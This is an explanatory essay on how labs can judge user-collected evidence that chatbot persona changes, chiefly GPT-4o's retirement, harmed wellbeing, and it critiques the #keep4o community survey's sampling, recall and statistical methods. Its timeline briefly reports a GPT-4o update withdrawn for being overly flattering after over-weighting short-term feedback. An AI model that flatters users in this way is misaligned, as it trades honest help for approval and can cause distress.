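# How AI labs should weigh community-collected evidence about the wellbeing effects of model changes

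## What a persona change is, and what it means to say it affected wellbeing

A persona change is a change in a chatbot's manner, meaning how warm it is, how much it flatters, and whether it will play a role such as friend or lover. Companies cause these changes by updating a model, replacing it, or routing conversations, which means automatically switching them to a different model from the one the user chose. Small persona changes are routine. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list five adjustments to the tone or conversational style of ChatGPT's everyday models between January and May 2026.

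Larger changes can set off protest, and the protesters often collect surveys, testimonies, petitions and archives of posts as evidence that the change hurt them. The best-known case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024 and kept as ChatGPT's default for 451 days, by the count in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). When OpenAI removed it, users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) collects posts from that protest, including one in which a user wrote, "I can't stop crying."

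On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) wrote that most people had moved to a newer model, "with only 0.1% of users still choosing GPT-4o each day." It acknowledged that the loss would "feel frustrating for some users".

The users' claim was about how badly some people fared, and the company's was about how many people used GPT-4o. A harm can be both grave and rare, and even a small percentage of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.1% of that is half a million. Campaigners also disputed the percentage. In a February 2026 petition, described in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), they objected that ChatGPT had for months been moving people to GPT-5 automatically, that anyone who wanted GPT-4o had to switch back by hand, and that free users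 could not select it at all. Even a perfect usage figure would not show what happened to those users.

### The main changes, in order

- February 2023: Replika, a companionship app, abruptly removed erotic role play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. The removal also hit adult subscribers outside Italy, some of whom took it as a romantic rejection, according to Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*.
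- 25 to 29 April 2025: OpenAI updated GPT-4o and withdrew the update four days later because the model had become "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blames too much weight on short-term feedback and concedes that such conversations can "cause distress".
- 7 August 2025: GPT-5 became the default and most users lost GPT-4o. Within days, after the protests, OpenAI gave paying subscribers the option of using it again.
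- September 2025: OpenAI announced in OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would route some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model whatever the user had picked. Late in the month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that tests had begun. The switch happened message by message, he said in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, and ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.
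- 13 February 2026: OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, after about two weeks' notice. Business, enterprise and education customers kept it inside custom versions of the chatbot until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.
- 15 July 2026: Doubao and Qwen, chatbots from the Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba, shut down the characters and companions that users had built, on the day that new rules on humanlike AI services took effect. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, reported that Doubao would let users export their conversations before deleting the data on 15 October. Tencent had removed a similar feature from its Yuanbao assistant in June, as *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026) notes.
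- October 2026: The GPT-4o campaign was still going. Its main petition had 23,930 signatures on 11 October, 量子位 reported, and a proposal of 7 October asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the trained numbers that anyone would need to run it.

The same argument has since begun again over voices. OpenAI plans to end ChatGPT's Standard and Advanced voice modes on 11 December 2026. McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*, reports OpenAI's claim that nearly all voice users have already moved to the replacement. The users who object in TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* describe what the old voices meant to them.

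The April 2025 case differs from the others in this list because the company held that the more flattering persona was harmful and that removing it was the remedy. Even if a model is bad for people to use, losing it could still be painful for them.

### Four quantities that the dispute runs together

Researchers can answer "Did the change harm people?" only after they define a target quantity, which specifies the exact effect, on which people, and compared with what. The question could refer to at least four such quantities.

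One is the effect of using one persona rather than another, or the persona effect for short. Take a single person and a fixed date, say three months after a switch. Let W stand for that person's wellbeing on that date, and write in brackets which model the person used before the switch and which after. Then:

persona effect = W(new, new) − W(old, old)

This compares always having had the new persona with always having had the old one, so nobody in the comparison loses a persona. OpenAI made a claim of this kind when it presented GPT-5 as reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" relative to GPT-4o (quoted in Wu).

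A current user faces something else, because that person has already used the old model and now has to stop:

effect of the change on a current user = W(old, new) − W(old, old)

This is the same person with and without the change, and it mixes two things. A line of algebra pulls them apart:

W(old, new) − W(old, old) = [W(old, new) − W(new, new)] + [W(new, new) − W(old, old)]

The right-hand bracket is the persona effect again. The left-hand bracket is transition harm, the distress that comes from losing or switching a model. It compares two cases in which the person ends up with the new persona, but had to give up the old one in only one of them. For example, suppose that on a wellbeing scale from 0 to 100, someone would score 60 with the old model throughout, 64 with the new one throughout, and 52 after being switched. The change lowers this person's score by 8 points, because the transition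 harm takes away 12 and the persona effect adds 4. The user who says the change hurt and the company that says the new persona is better for people are both right.

The measured effect also depends on when it is measured. Grief over a lost model may fade in weeks, while an effect of daily flattery, if there is one, could take months to build up, so a survey in the first week and a study after a year may disagree without either being wrong. The size of transition harm also depends on how the company makes the switch. For *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天*, the Chinese journalist 姜 (2026) interviewed more than ten users about the shutdowns of July 2026. One paid to export 35,000 chat records and rebuilt her companion on another service within days; she found it diminished but was glad to have it. A graduate student could not transfer her records, because another user had created the character she talked to.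 "Without the change" can therefore mean keeping the old model for good, or losing it with more notice and a working export tool. A lab considering a postponement needs to compare the planned retirement with a later or gentler one, and the difference may be much smaller than in a comparison with no retirement at all.

Averages, whether of persona effects or of transition harm, are a poor guide to the share of users who were seriously harmed. Measuring that share requires a threshold for serious harm, such as a new episode of depression, and a denominator. If everyone who chose GPT-4o on a given day had been seriously harmed, they would still have made up only 0.1% of the user base, by OpenAI's figure. But that figure doesn't limit the share among people who relied on GPT-4o, which could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

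The last question is whether the change seriously harmed anyone at all. A single case can be enough to establish this, without a representative sample, provided that someone can show that the change caused the harm. Testimony is most useful on this question, but people on both sides tend to confuse it with the others. Campaigners generalize from their own experience to users as a whole, while critics conclude that the harm did not happen because the people reporting it are unrepresentative.

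### How researchers measure wellbeing

Posts are only a rough guide to how people are doing. The research Boles describes counted words such as "depressed" and "can't cope" on Reddit forums. Its lead researcher, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, cautioned that these are markers in language, not clinical assessments. Studies that question people directly usually use a few standard measures.

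| Measure | What it covers | Sample item | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO-5 | Positive wellbeing over the past two weeks | "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits" | Five items, rescaled to 0–100; higher is better |
| PHQ-9 | Symptoms of depression over the past two weeks | "Little interest or pleasure in doing things" | Nine items, 0–27; higher is worse, and 10 is a common cut-off for probable depression |
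| UCLA loneliness scale | How often a person feels alone or left out | "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" | Twenty items, 20–80; higher is lonelier; shorter versions exist |
| Momentary mood | Feeling at the moment of asking | "How happy do you feel right now?" | Usually a single slider or a few ratings, repeated over days |

None of the four measures was designed to capture grief for a chatbot, and the choice among them can determine the result. WHO-5 and PHQ-9 cover the previous two weeks, so a survey taken three days after a model disappears mostly reflects the time before. A momentary mood rating will register a bad evening but cannot show that someone has become depressed. The loneliness item does not specify human companionship, so a person who counted a chatbot as a companion could truthfully give a worse answer the day after losing it, even if their human relationships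 had not changed.

### How sincere answers can still mislead

Selection bias arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't in what a study measures. Suppose a model has 100,000 users and 5% of them are badly affected by losing it. If 10% of those users fill in a survey but only 1% of the rest do, the survey gets 500 answers from the first group and 950 from the second. Even if everyone answers honestly, about a third of respondents will report being badly affected, though only 5% of users were. Posts can also come from a small group of people. The 1,482 #keep4o posts that Lai studied came from 381 accounts.

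Response bias is error in the answers themselves, caused by faulty memory, leading wording, expectation or the wish to help a cause. Lai points out that people write posts for an audience and may heighten grief or outrage for effect. People may also play down their feelings. Many of the Chinese users whom 姜 describes insisted in public that they had no emotional dependence on their companions and were only defending their digital property, because they thought this would make others take them more seriously. Several had stopped mentioning the relationship after family or friends scorned it. A survey of these users could understate how attached they were.

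Even a complete and honest record of how people felt does not show why they felt that way, because several causes may have acted at the same time. This problem is called confounding. One of 姜's interviewees went to talk to her companion just after a death in her family and found it gone. If she had filled in a PHQ-9 that week, no one could have told how much each loss contributed to her score. Confounding can also affect all users at once. On 10 February 2026, three days before GPT-4o was removed, OpenAI gave the model most users would be moved to a more "measured and grounded" tone, according to its release notes. A comparison of users' wellbeing in January and March would therefore include any effects of that change as well as those of losing GPT-4o.

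The usual way to rule out other causes is to use a control group of similar people who do not undergo the change over the same period. Their outcomes are used to estimate what would have happened to the affected people without the change. If both groups get worse by the same amount, something other than the change caused the decline. The business and education customers who kept GPT-4o for seven extra weeks would make a poor control group, because someone who uses a custom assistant at work probably differs a good deal from someone who talks to ChatGPT at night. Random assignment solves that problem because it makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that no one thought to measure.

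Blinding means keeping participants from knowing which condition they are in, so that their expectations don't affect their answers. It is clearly desirable for measuring the persona effect, because people who believe they have the "cold" model may rate it as cold. It works less well for transition harm, because part of what hurts is knowing that the old model is gone. A trial that hid the switch would remove some of the harm it was meant to measure.

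Because studies use different scales, researchers often convert their results into standard deviation (sd) units, which express an effect as a share of the usual spread between people. If WHO-5 scores have an sd of 20 points, an average fall of 4 points is 0.2 sd, which most researchers would call small. Converting makes a loneliness result and a mood result roughly comparable, but each result is still an average. Suppose that 2% of users drop by 40 points, from good spirits to near despair, and the other 98% do not change. The average falls by 0.8 points, or 0.04 sd, which many studies would be too small to distinguish from zero.

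## User-run surveys, with the GPT-4o community survey examined step by step

Users can't assign one another to different models or read a company's logs, so they collect numbers by surveying each other. The GPT-4o campaign took most of its wellbeing figures from one such survey, *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025). Duchesne and Xu addressed the results to the justice departments of California and Delaware and to OpenAI. Duchesne was a doctoral student in plant science. Both authors disclose at the start that they belong to the #keep4o community and use GPT-4o as an aid themselves.

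On 4 December 2025, Duchesne and Xu posted a link to the survey under #keep4o on X and on the Reddit forum r/chatgptcomplaints. They called it a "GPT-4o impacts survey" or a "GPT-4o accessibility impacts survey", and told participants that the answers would support "evidence-based advocacy" and "legal analysis", among other things. Within about ten days, 659 people had answered. Duchesne and Xu removed 14 who had failed checks that they had used the models and were paying attention, which left 645. Of these, 421 still used GPT-4o and nearly 130 had left ChatGPT. In early February 2026, Duchesne and Xu emailed a second questionnaire to respondents who used GPT-4o as an aid for a disability, illness or mental health condition. Half of them (110 people) replied.

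In the main results below, "life state" is a respondent's own 1 to 10 rating of their functioning and wellbeing, and "conditions" covers disabilities, illnesses and mental health conditions.

| Result | Who answered | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Change in life state from before GPT-4o to the period of stable access | 258 current users with conditions; 145 without | +4.1; +3.0 |
| Change in life state after 7 August 2025 | The same people | −4.1; −3.8 |
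| Harm to sleep, stress or wellbeing since 7 August | 421 current users | 70% |
| Found no adequate substitute | About 220 current users with conditions who had looked for one | 95% |
| Lost necessary support at a critical moment because of routing | 256 current users with conditions; 165 without | 55%; 35% |
| Expect severe or catastrophic harm if GPT-4o goes for good | Current users with conditions; without | 64%; 49% |

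The first round closed two months before OpenAI removed GPT-4o, so none of these figures measures the effect of the removal. Current users still had the model, although they had lost it for a few days in August and OpenAI had been routing some of their messages elsewhere since September. Most of those with conditions called it a significant or essential aid. Yet on average, they rated their lives no better than before they first used it. Routing may have eliminated the whole benefit, or some people may have given that autumn a low rating because they were angry with OpenAI; the answers fit either explanation.

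### How the invitation can change the answers

Recruiting through a protest hashtag creates selection bias because it brings in people with a grievance. The invitation can also change how a person answers. Someone who wavers between "moderate" and "severe" has a reason to choose "severe" if the answer may end up in a legal analysis, and can do so honestly. Nobody knows how much this affected the survey's results, because everyone received the same invitation.

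Organizers would put less pressure on respondents by using a neutral invitation, such as one to a survey about how people use ChatGPT, or by starting with a standard measure such as WHO-5 before any question mentions GPT-4o. They could measure the bias by randomly giving half the participants the campaign wording and half the neutral wording. They could also ask about harm from an update that never happened. If 15% of respondents report some, readers will know to discount the other reports of harm.

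### Ratings from memory

Respondents gave all three life-state ratings in one sitting. Some had to think back a year and a half, to before GPT-4o's launch, and compare that time with the previous summer and with the present.

*Depression, anxiety and PTSD symptoms before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Young, Purves and colleagues, 2023) checked memories of this kind against records. About 12,700 of the British participants, nearly all with a history of depression or anxiety, had filled in the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire before the pandemic and did so again in its first months. Their average score had fallen by 0.43 points, which means slightly less depression, yet 63% said their depression had got worse. When all 34,465 participants scored their earlier selves from memory, depression appeared to have risen by 2.4 points, or about 0.5 standard deviations. Bad memory may not explain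 the whole gap, since people often join a study of depression when they are doing badly, and their recorded baseline may have been worse than their usual state. Still, the decline people remember can clearly differ from the change that took place.

A smaller study is closer to the GPT-4o case, because autistic users are one of the groups that Duchesne and Xu single out. Bundy, Mandy and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of early stages of COVID-19 on the mental health*, followed 70 autistic adults in Britain from just before the first lockdown until some weeks into it. More than half said they had become sadder, more anxious and more stressed, but measured anxiety and stress had fallen on average, and depression had not changed. Still, a fifth had become reliably more anxious and over a third more depressed, so the impression of getting worse was correct for a sizeable minority.

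The errors depend partly on how people feel when they answer. In *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?*, Prati and Senik (2020) compared people's memories with what they had told a British household survey a year earlier. Fewer than half of the answers about whether life had improved, worsened or stayed the same matched the record. Dissatisfied people tended to exaggerate how much their lives had worsened, and satisfied people how much theirs had improved. Prati and Senik's *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* later found the same pattern among more than 60,000 adults in four countries. Many of the GPT-4o respondents were unhappy when they answered, so they probably overstated the fall since August. It is less clear whether they also overstated the earlier gain, because they were unhappy while recalling both periods.

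People also fill gaps in memory by inferring what must have happened. *Relationships Between Self-Rated Health at Three Time Points* offers this as one explanation of why people recall their past health as better than it probably was: they know that health declines with age, so they infer that theirs must once have been good. Someone convinced that GPT-4o greatly improved their life could similarly infer that they were doing badly before they used it and well while they did. In *Memory accuracy and the ability to recall psychological distress and behavior* (2018), a dissertation with only 20 participants, people tended to remember more distress before therapy than they had reported at the time, which would make therapy look more effective than it was. Since the errors can go in either direction, there is no standard correction to subtract from 4.1.

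It can also be reasonable to ask people to rate their past from the present, because the standards they judge by may have changed, which researchers call response shift. *Developing a patient-centered outcome measure for complementary and alternative medicine therapies II* quotes a participant who said, "I never knew that I could feel like this". A GPT-4o user who had never found conversation easy might have rated their life a 5 in 2023 but, having since experienced something better, rate that same life a 2 now, and the 5 isn't obviously more accurate.

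A remembered baseline can reverse a survey's result. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* gives the example of an imaginary patient who rates his health at 5 out of 10 and remembers it as 9 six months earlier, but his file from that visit records a 3. His health seems to have fallen by four points when measured from memory, although it rose by two according to the record. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015) conclude in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* that asking people to recall their baseline replaces some biases with others. Researchers can address this by recording a baseline before the change and also asking for the remembered one afterwards, so that readers can see how far the two differ.

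It was feasible to collect a baseline for GPT-4o. OpenAI announced the retirement on 29 January 2026. WHO-5 covers the previous two weeks, so a score from 30 January would mostly have described life before the news. Duchesne and Xu sent their second questionnaire on 2 February, eleven days before the removal, but the results they report from it include no standard measure of respondents' wellbeing that week. A user group that expects more retirements could run a short wellbeing survey every month, so that it has a baseline when the next one is announced.

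### Expected harm and actual harm

Among current users with conditions, 64% expected severe or catastrophic harm from permanently losing GPT-4o. The more someone relied on the model as an aid, the more harm they expected (a correlation of 0.47). Duchesne and Xu mostly describe this harm as "anticipated", though they discuss it under the heading "Disproportionate Harms of Removal". By 10 February, campaigners had dropped the qualification, writing in the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) that the retirement "will disproportionately harm individuals with disabilities" and citing the statistics on expected harm as support.

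People often overestimate how strongly and how long an event will affect them, a tendency psychologists call impact bias. When they imagine a loss, they think about little else and forget that the rest of life will go on and that they will adapt. The economist Richard Easterlin, quoted by Prati and Senik, made a related argument about income. He wrote that "experienced happiness is systematically different from projected happiness" because people don't foresee that their aspirations will change too.

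Chatbot users have predicted how they would feel about losing a chatbot, but it seems no study has checked those predictions. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research in which users of the companion app Replika rated how much they would mourn various losses. They expected to mourn their AI companion more than any other technology, and only a pet more than the companion. If people exaggerate all such losses to the same degree, the ranking still holds even though the levels are too high. The gap between 64% and 49% in the GPT-4o survey might hold for the same reason, but it might not if the people who rely on the model most also most underestimate how well they would cope.

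The forecasts still have some value. Somebody who expects a catastrophe is frightened now, and fear during the notice period is part of transition harm. A few people may also be hit harder than they expected, despite the impact bias. Duchesne and Xu had email addresses for respondents who had written down a forecast. Surveying the same people again some months after 13 February 2026 would show how many of those who expected a catastrophe had one, and would help the next lab or campaign decide how far to trust such forecasts.

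### One-sided options and different questions for different people

Some questions left little room for a mild answer. Duchesne and Xu asked autistic users whether GPT-4o served as a "cognitive bridge", meaning that its predictable patterns helped them process information and deal with other people. The only positive answers were that it helped significantly or was essential, and 90 percent of 78 respondents chose one of them. Duchesne and Xu concede that the lack of a moderate option may have inflated the result, but note that the same respondents chose lower levels elsewhere in the survey.

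Another question concerned the GPT-5 launch event, where OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Of the respondents who had seen the demonstration, 70 percent chose "Offensive - Deeply disrespectful to users who rely on the model". They could call the eulogy offensive only by also agreeing that it disrespected these users, so the figure can't show how many found it merely tasteless. Balanced options have the same number of steps on each side of a neutral midpoint, and their labels contain no arguments. Testing the draft questions on a few people who like the new model also helps.

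A less visible fault, which affects one of the report's main arguments, is that the survey asked former and current users different questions. Duchesne and Xu conclude that the people who relied on GPT-4o most were disproportionately driven away, because 75.2% of former users rated its help as significant or essential, against 58.9% of current users. Former users were asked directly to rate how much GPT-4o helped on a five-point scale. Current users first had to say whether they used it as an accessibility aid at all, and about 67 people with conditions said they used it for other purposes. Duchesne and Xu list this difference among their limitations and say that it probably undercounts heavy reliance among current users.

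Of the 304 current users in the comparison, about 179 chose one of the top two levels. Without the 67 who said no at the first step, the share is 179 out of 237, or 75.5%, and the difference from former users disappears. Those 67 would probably have given lower ratings than the rest, so some of the original 16-point gap may be real, but the survey can't show how much because the two groups answered different questions.

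### Percentages that depend on who was left to answer

The finding that 95% could not replace GPT-4o comes from current users only. Anyone who had found a good replacement had a reason to leave, and the figure excludes those who did. Among former users, 34% of those who had used GPT-4o mainly for accessibility gave a suitable alternative as a reason for leaving, as did 49% of the others. A fair estimate would have to cover everyone who ever relied on the model, including people who left happily and no longer read r/chatgptcomplaints.

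The campaign has emphasized therapists' reported views. In the second questionnaire, 47% of 75 people said that their therapist or specialist viewed their use of GPT-4o positively, and nobody reported concern. That is about 35 of the 645 people who took the original survey, and no therapists took part. Therapists mostly know what clients choose to tell them about their chatbot use, and clients may mistake polite interest for approval. Someone whose therapist objected may have stopped mentioning the chatbot or stopped going to therapy. With clients' permission, researchers could ask the therapists directly.

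When these answers reached the public, readers could no longer see how few people had given them. Campaigners wrote in the press release that "47% of surveyed users" reported a favourable view from their therapists, without mentioning that only 75 people had answered the question. The #Keep4o Community (2026) put the same answers under the heading "Therapists Agree" in a case file it sent to OpenAI in May, and described the survey there as an academic study.

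Even in a random sample, numbers this small would be imprecise. The margin of error on 47% of 75 people is about 11 points either way, though printing "35 people" next to "47%" would have helped readers more than any formula. When nobody out of n people reports something, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 4% for 75 people. All 80 people who had tried GPT-5.2 as a replacement said it didn't meet their accessibility needs, so by the same rule it could still meet the needs of up to about 4% of such users. These formulas account only for chance in sampling, and the 80 were people who had stayed with GPT-4o for months and then answered an email about it in the week after OpenAI announced its end.

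### The comparison with antidepressants

The survey's most quoted claim is that GPT-4o's effect was comparable to that of antidepressants. This comparison starts from the size of the gain. Among 263 users with conditions, life state rose by 4.14 points on average, with an sd of 2.38, so the gain was 4.14 / 2.38 = 1.7 sd. That is very large, but this sd is the spread of the changes, whereas most studies use the spread between people. The two are the same if the "before" and "during" ratings are equally spread out and correlate at 0.5. If they correlate at 0.8, the gain is 1.1 times the sd between people, which is still very large.

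Duchesne and Xu base their comparison on a different figure. They ran a regression to see how well people's reliance on GPT-4o as an aid, rated from 1 to 5, predicted their improvement in life state. Reliance explained 8.4% of the variation between people (R² = 0.084). For antidepressants they took an advantage over placebo of d = 0.30 to 0.36, where d is a difference between two groups in sd units. For two groups of equal size, d converts to R² like this:

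R² = d² / (d² + 4)

This gives 0.022 for d = 0.30 and 0.031 for d = 0.36, so their conversion to "R² ≈ .02–.03" is right. On paper, GPT-4o then looks about three times as strong.

But the two figures measure different things. In an antidepressant trial, researchers randomly assign people to the drug or a placebo. Many people on the placebo also get better, and the 0.30 is what remains after researchers subtract their improvement. Everyone in the survey used GPT-4o, so there is no comparison group whose improvement could be subtracted. The R² measures how closely two answers go together, not how much anyone gained. If GPT-4o had raised every user's life state by four points, reliance would have predicted nothing and R² would have been zero. If it had made everyone worse off, but heavy users a little less so, R² could still have been 8.4%.

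The same person also gave both answers, minutes apart. Suppose relying on GPT-4o did nothing for anyone's life, but people who are fond of it rate both their reliance and their improvement higher. If fondness correlates at 0.54 with each rating, the ratings correlate with each other at 0.54 × 0.54 = 0.29, and the square of 0.29 is 0.084. A moderate correlation between fondness and each rating could therefore produce the whole result. According to the University of Lucerne's *Behaviour and emotions*, people in psychological distress who look back overestimate how closely their behaviour, feelings and symptoms were connected. That research concerns links within one person's life rather than differences between people, but it is another reason to distrust a correlation based on memory.

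The report also contains some errors. Its key findings give the variation "explained by GPT-4o accessibility benefits" as 8.4% to 12.1%, a range that campaigners presented in the press release as "Clinical Efficacy". Only the 8.4% refers to reliance alone. The upper figure comes from a regression that also includes hours of use, age, gender and whether the person lives in the United States, and adding predictors for the same people can never lower R². Judging by its title, one of the two reviews cited for the antidepressant figure is about psychotherapies. The report also claims that benefits rose in step with reliance, but they did not at the top of the reliance scale. Users who called GPT-4o a significant aid gained 4.8 points and those who called it essential gained 4.7, although a rating scale that stops at 10 may have hidden a difference.

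### Why adding age, gender and hours doesn't rule out other causes

When Duchesne and Xu added those other variables, reliance still predicted improvement, and none of the added variables was statistically significant. They concluded that the relationship is "not confounded by demographic or usage factors". But a variable that isn't statistically significant in a sample of 250 people may still matter. More importantly, age and gender were not the most likely confounders.

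Many people turn to a chatbot at a low point, such as a breakup or a new diagnosis, and most low points pass. Someone who starts using GPT-4o at a life state of 3, relies on it every night and is at 7 a year later will report heavy reliance and a gain of four points, even if they would have recovered just as well without it. A new medication or a better job in the same year would have a similar effect on the figures. Adjusting for age doesn't solve this problem, because some people of the same age started in a crisis and others did not. To solve it, researchers would need to follow people in similar trouble who used another chatbot or none, or assign the chatbots at random.

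Duchesne and Xu raise this problem themselves in criticizing two 2025 studies of chatbot use and wellbeing by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They object that periods of heavy use may coincide with crises that cause both the use and the distress. This is a fair objection to reading a correlation between heavy use and loneliness as harm, and it applies equally to reading a correlation between reliance and recovery as benefit.

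### When a study needs a baseline from before AI use

Their main criticism of the OpenAI–MIT studies is that neither measured wellbeing before people started using AI. Without that baseline, nobody can tell whether a heavy user whose loneliness stays level has never improved or has kept a large improvement from the first months of use.

Whether this matters depends on the target quantity. In the notation W(before the switch, after the switch), with "none" for a life without a chatbot, Duchesne and Xu are interested in

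benefit of having GPT-4o = W(old, old) − W(none, none)

For this quantity, the GPT-4o community survey is right that a study which begins after years of use can miss most of the effect. But the survey also has no measurement from before people began using the model, and relies on their memories of how they were. Even a score recorded in 2023 would not be enough by itself, since it would show how someone was then, not how they would have been in 2025 without GPT-4o.

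The objection fails for the persona effect and the effect of a switch on current users, because both compare one model with another. Someone who drops from 8 to 6 when a model changes has lost two points, whether they were at 3 or at 7 before they first used ChatGPT, so the useful baseline is their score just before the switch. One of the two OpenAI–MIT studies was a randomised trial, and random assignment evens out, on average, all differences between groups, including differences in people's lives before AI. The objection therefore doesn't weaken that trial's comparisons between randomly assigned groups. It counts only against using these studies to judge whether long-term users would be better off without a chatbot.

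### What the survey gets right, and two claims worth testing

Duchesne and Xu did several things that professional researchers often neglect. They declared their interest and asked readers to look for bias. They published the questionnaire and analysis code, and offered the data to other researchers on request. In their limitations section, they warned that the sample is self-selected and that the results "should not be generalized to average ChatGPT users". Most of the criticisms above are possible only because they disclosed so much. The campaigners who quoted the percentages in the press release omitted these warnings.

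Publishing code lets others check the arithmetic, but it doesn't show which analyses the authors tried and dropped. Preregistration does more, because researchers publish their questions and planned analyses before they see any data. An analyst with no stake would also help, and would probably have caught the problem with the 12.1% figure. For some analyses, the authors also excluded people who used GPT-4o as an aid but had listed no recognised condition, "to better fit ADA standards" (the Americans with Disabilities Act). That makes sense for a legal complaint, but less sense for measuring who benefits.

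An independent survey can still involve the people affected. *The AI Quagmire* (2026) reports on a national survey of AI users with and without disabilities. A working group of 19 disability organisations helped shape the questions, and the American Foundation for the Blind did the analysis. A lab could make the same arrangement, with a user campaign helping to shape the questions and an outside statistician analysing the answers.

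The GPT-4o survey is most useful as a source of specific claims that others can test. One claim is that disabled people use the model as an assistive technology, so a change of manner that is a nuisance to most users takes away something disabled users need. AFB's research supports the first half of this claim. It found that people reported benefits from AI in communication and productivity, along with persistent accessibility barriers. For notetaking and writing, 55% of blind and low-vision users called AI extremely helpful, compared with 47% of sighted users. But those figures are about AI in general and don't show whether GPT-4o had something its successors lack. Researchers could test that by giving disabled users GPT-4o and a successor for the same tasks.

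The other claim is that routing takes support away when people most need it. Among current users, 55% of those with conditions said they had lost necessary support at a critical moment because of routing, against 35% of the rest. The gap between the two groups is more reliable than either percentage alone, since the invitation and the mood of the forum may have inflated both. The gap could still be biased, because people with conditions had an extra reason to report harm in a survey advertised as being about accessibility. But routing could plausibly take support away at such moments, since OpenAI designed it for sensitive conversations, and 92% of current users said it happened when they were sharing personal experiences or feelings.

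OpenAI can look up how often it switches such conversations to another model and how many people stop writing afterwards. But Duchesne and Xu asked about avoiding GPT-4o in a difficult moment for fear of being switched. Someone who never starts the conversation leaves no message to count, so the company can learn of it only by asking.

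## Who answers an opt-in survey, and what weighting can correct

The 645 people who answered the GPT-4o community survey selected themselves, as Duchesne and Xu acknowledge. The possible effect of self-selection on a result can be calculated, and surprisingly little self-selection is needed to shift one.

### From willingness to answer to error

The arithmetic comes from Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*. Give every user two numbers. G is 1 if the change harmed that user and 0 if it didn't, and R is 1 if the user answered the survey and 0 otherwise. There are N users and n of them answered, so the average of R is f = n/N. The share of respondents who were harmed is the average of R × G divided by the average of R. The survey's error is the difference between that share and the true one:

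error = avg(RG)/avg(R) − avg(G) = [avg(RG) − avg(R) × avg(G)] / avg(R)

The part in square brackets is the covariance of R and G, which equals their correlation ρ times their two standard deviations. The standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Writing σ for that of G and putting n/N back in for f gives

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

This is an identity, so it holds for any survey with accurate answers, however people came to take it.

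Assume that 800,000 people were using GPT-4o, which is OpenAI's 0.1% applied to 800 million ChatGPT users, and that a change harmed exactly half of them. For an even split, σ is 0.5. With 645 answers the middle term is √(799,355/645) = 35.2. If the correlation between being harmed and answering is 0.01, then

error = 0.01 × 35.2 × 0.5 = 0.176

and the survey reports about 68% instead of 50%. The usual margin of error for 645 answers is about 4 points either way, which doesn't come close to covering the gap.

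In a random sample, chance alone produces a correlation of about 1/√N in size, which is 0.0011 here, and the typical error is 2 points. Meng's formula for the effective sample size, the size of a random sample that would do as badly as the self-selected one, is n/(N − n) × 1/ρ², which comes to 8. So the 645 volunteers give an estimate about as accurate as one from eight people picked at random, provided that all eight answer.

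When so few users answer, a correlation of 0.01 can reflect a large difference in response rates. Even if all 645 respondents had been harmed, the correlation would be only 0.028. A correlation of 0.01 means that 436 of the 400,000 harmed users answered and 209 of the 400,000 others did, so harmed users were about twice as likely to answer. That is not an extreme assumption for a survey that people found through a protest hashtag.

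More answers don't reduce the error if they come from the same mix of people. Ten times as many, in the same two-to-one proportion, would leave the error at 18 points but shrink the reported margin of error from 4 points to just over 1. In Meng's words, "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." His main example is a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election, in which the correlation between answering and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. With that correlation, 2.3 million answers, or 1% of all eligible voters, would measure Trump's support no better than 400 answers from a random sample.

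Nobody can calculate ρ from the answers alone, because the file includes only people who answered. Meng could calculate it only because the true vote was known after the election.

### How many times likelier to answer?

The correlation is an awkward thing to guess at, since its possible range depends on how many people answered. It is easier to think about how many times likelier harmed users were to answer than everyone else. Call this ratio k. If the true share of harmed users is p, then harmed and unharmed respondents turn up in the proportion k × p to 1 − p. Solving for p gives the true share from the reported share s:

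p = s / (s + k(1 − s))

The true odds of harm are the reported odds divided by k. In the community survey, 70% of current users reported harm to their sleep, stress or wellbeing, so the true share is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3k). The table also includes a rarer harm that 10% of respondents report.

| k | True share if 70% report harm | True share if 10% report harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 18% |
| 1 | 70% | 10% |
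| 2 | 54% | 5% |
| 5 | 32% | 2% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.6% |

k can easily be large because the steps multiply. If harmed users were five times as likely to see the link, and twice as likely to fill in the survey after seeing it, k would be 10 and the 70% would fall to 19%. But k can also be below 1. A person who has become depressed may not have the energy for a questionnaire, and one who cancelled ChatGPT in disgust may have stopped reading about it.

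By the same formula, a sceptic who accepts that the answers were honest but believes that only 1% of users were harmed has to suppose that harmed users were about 230 times as likely to respond as unharmed users. That is possible if the survey spread through a hashtag, but the sceptic would need to argue for it.

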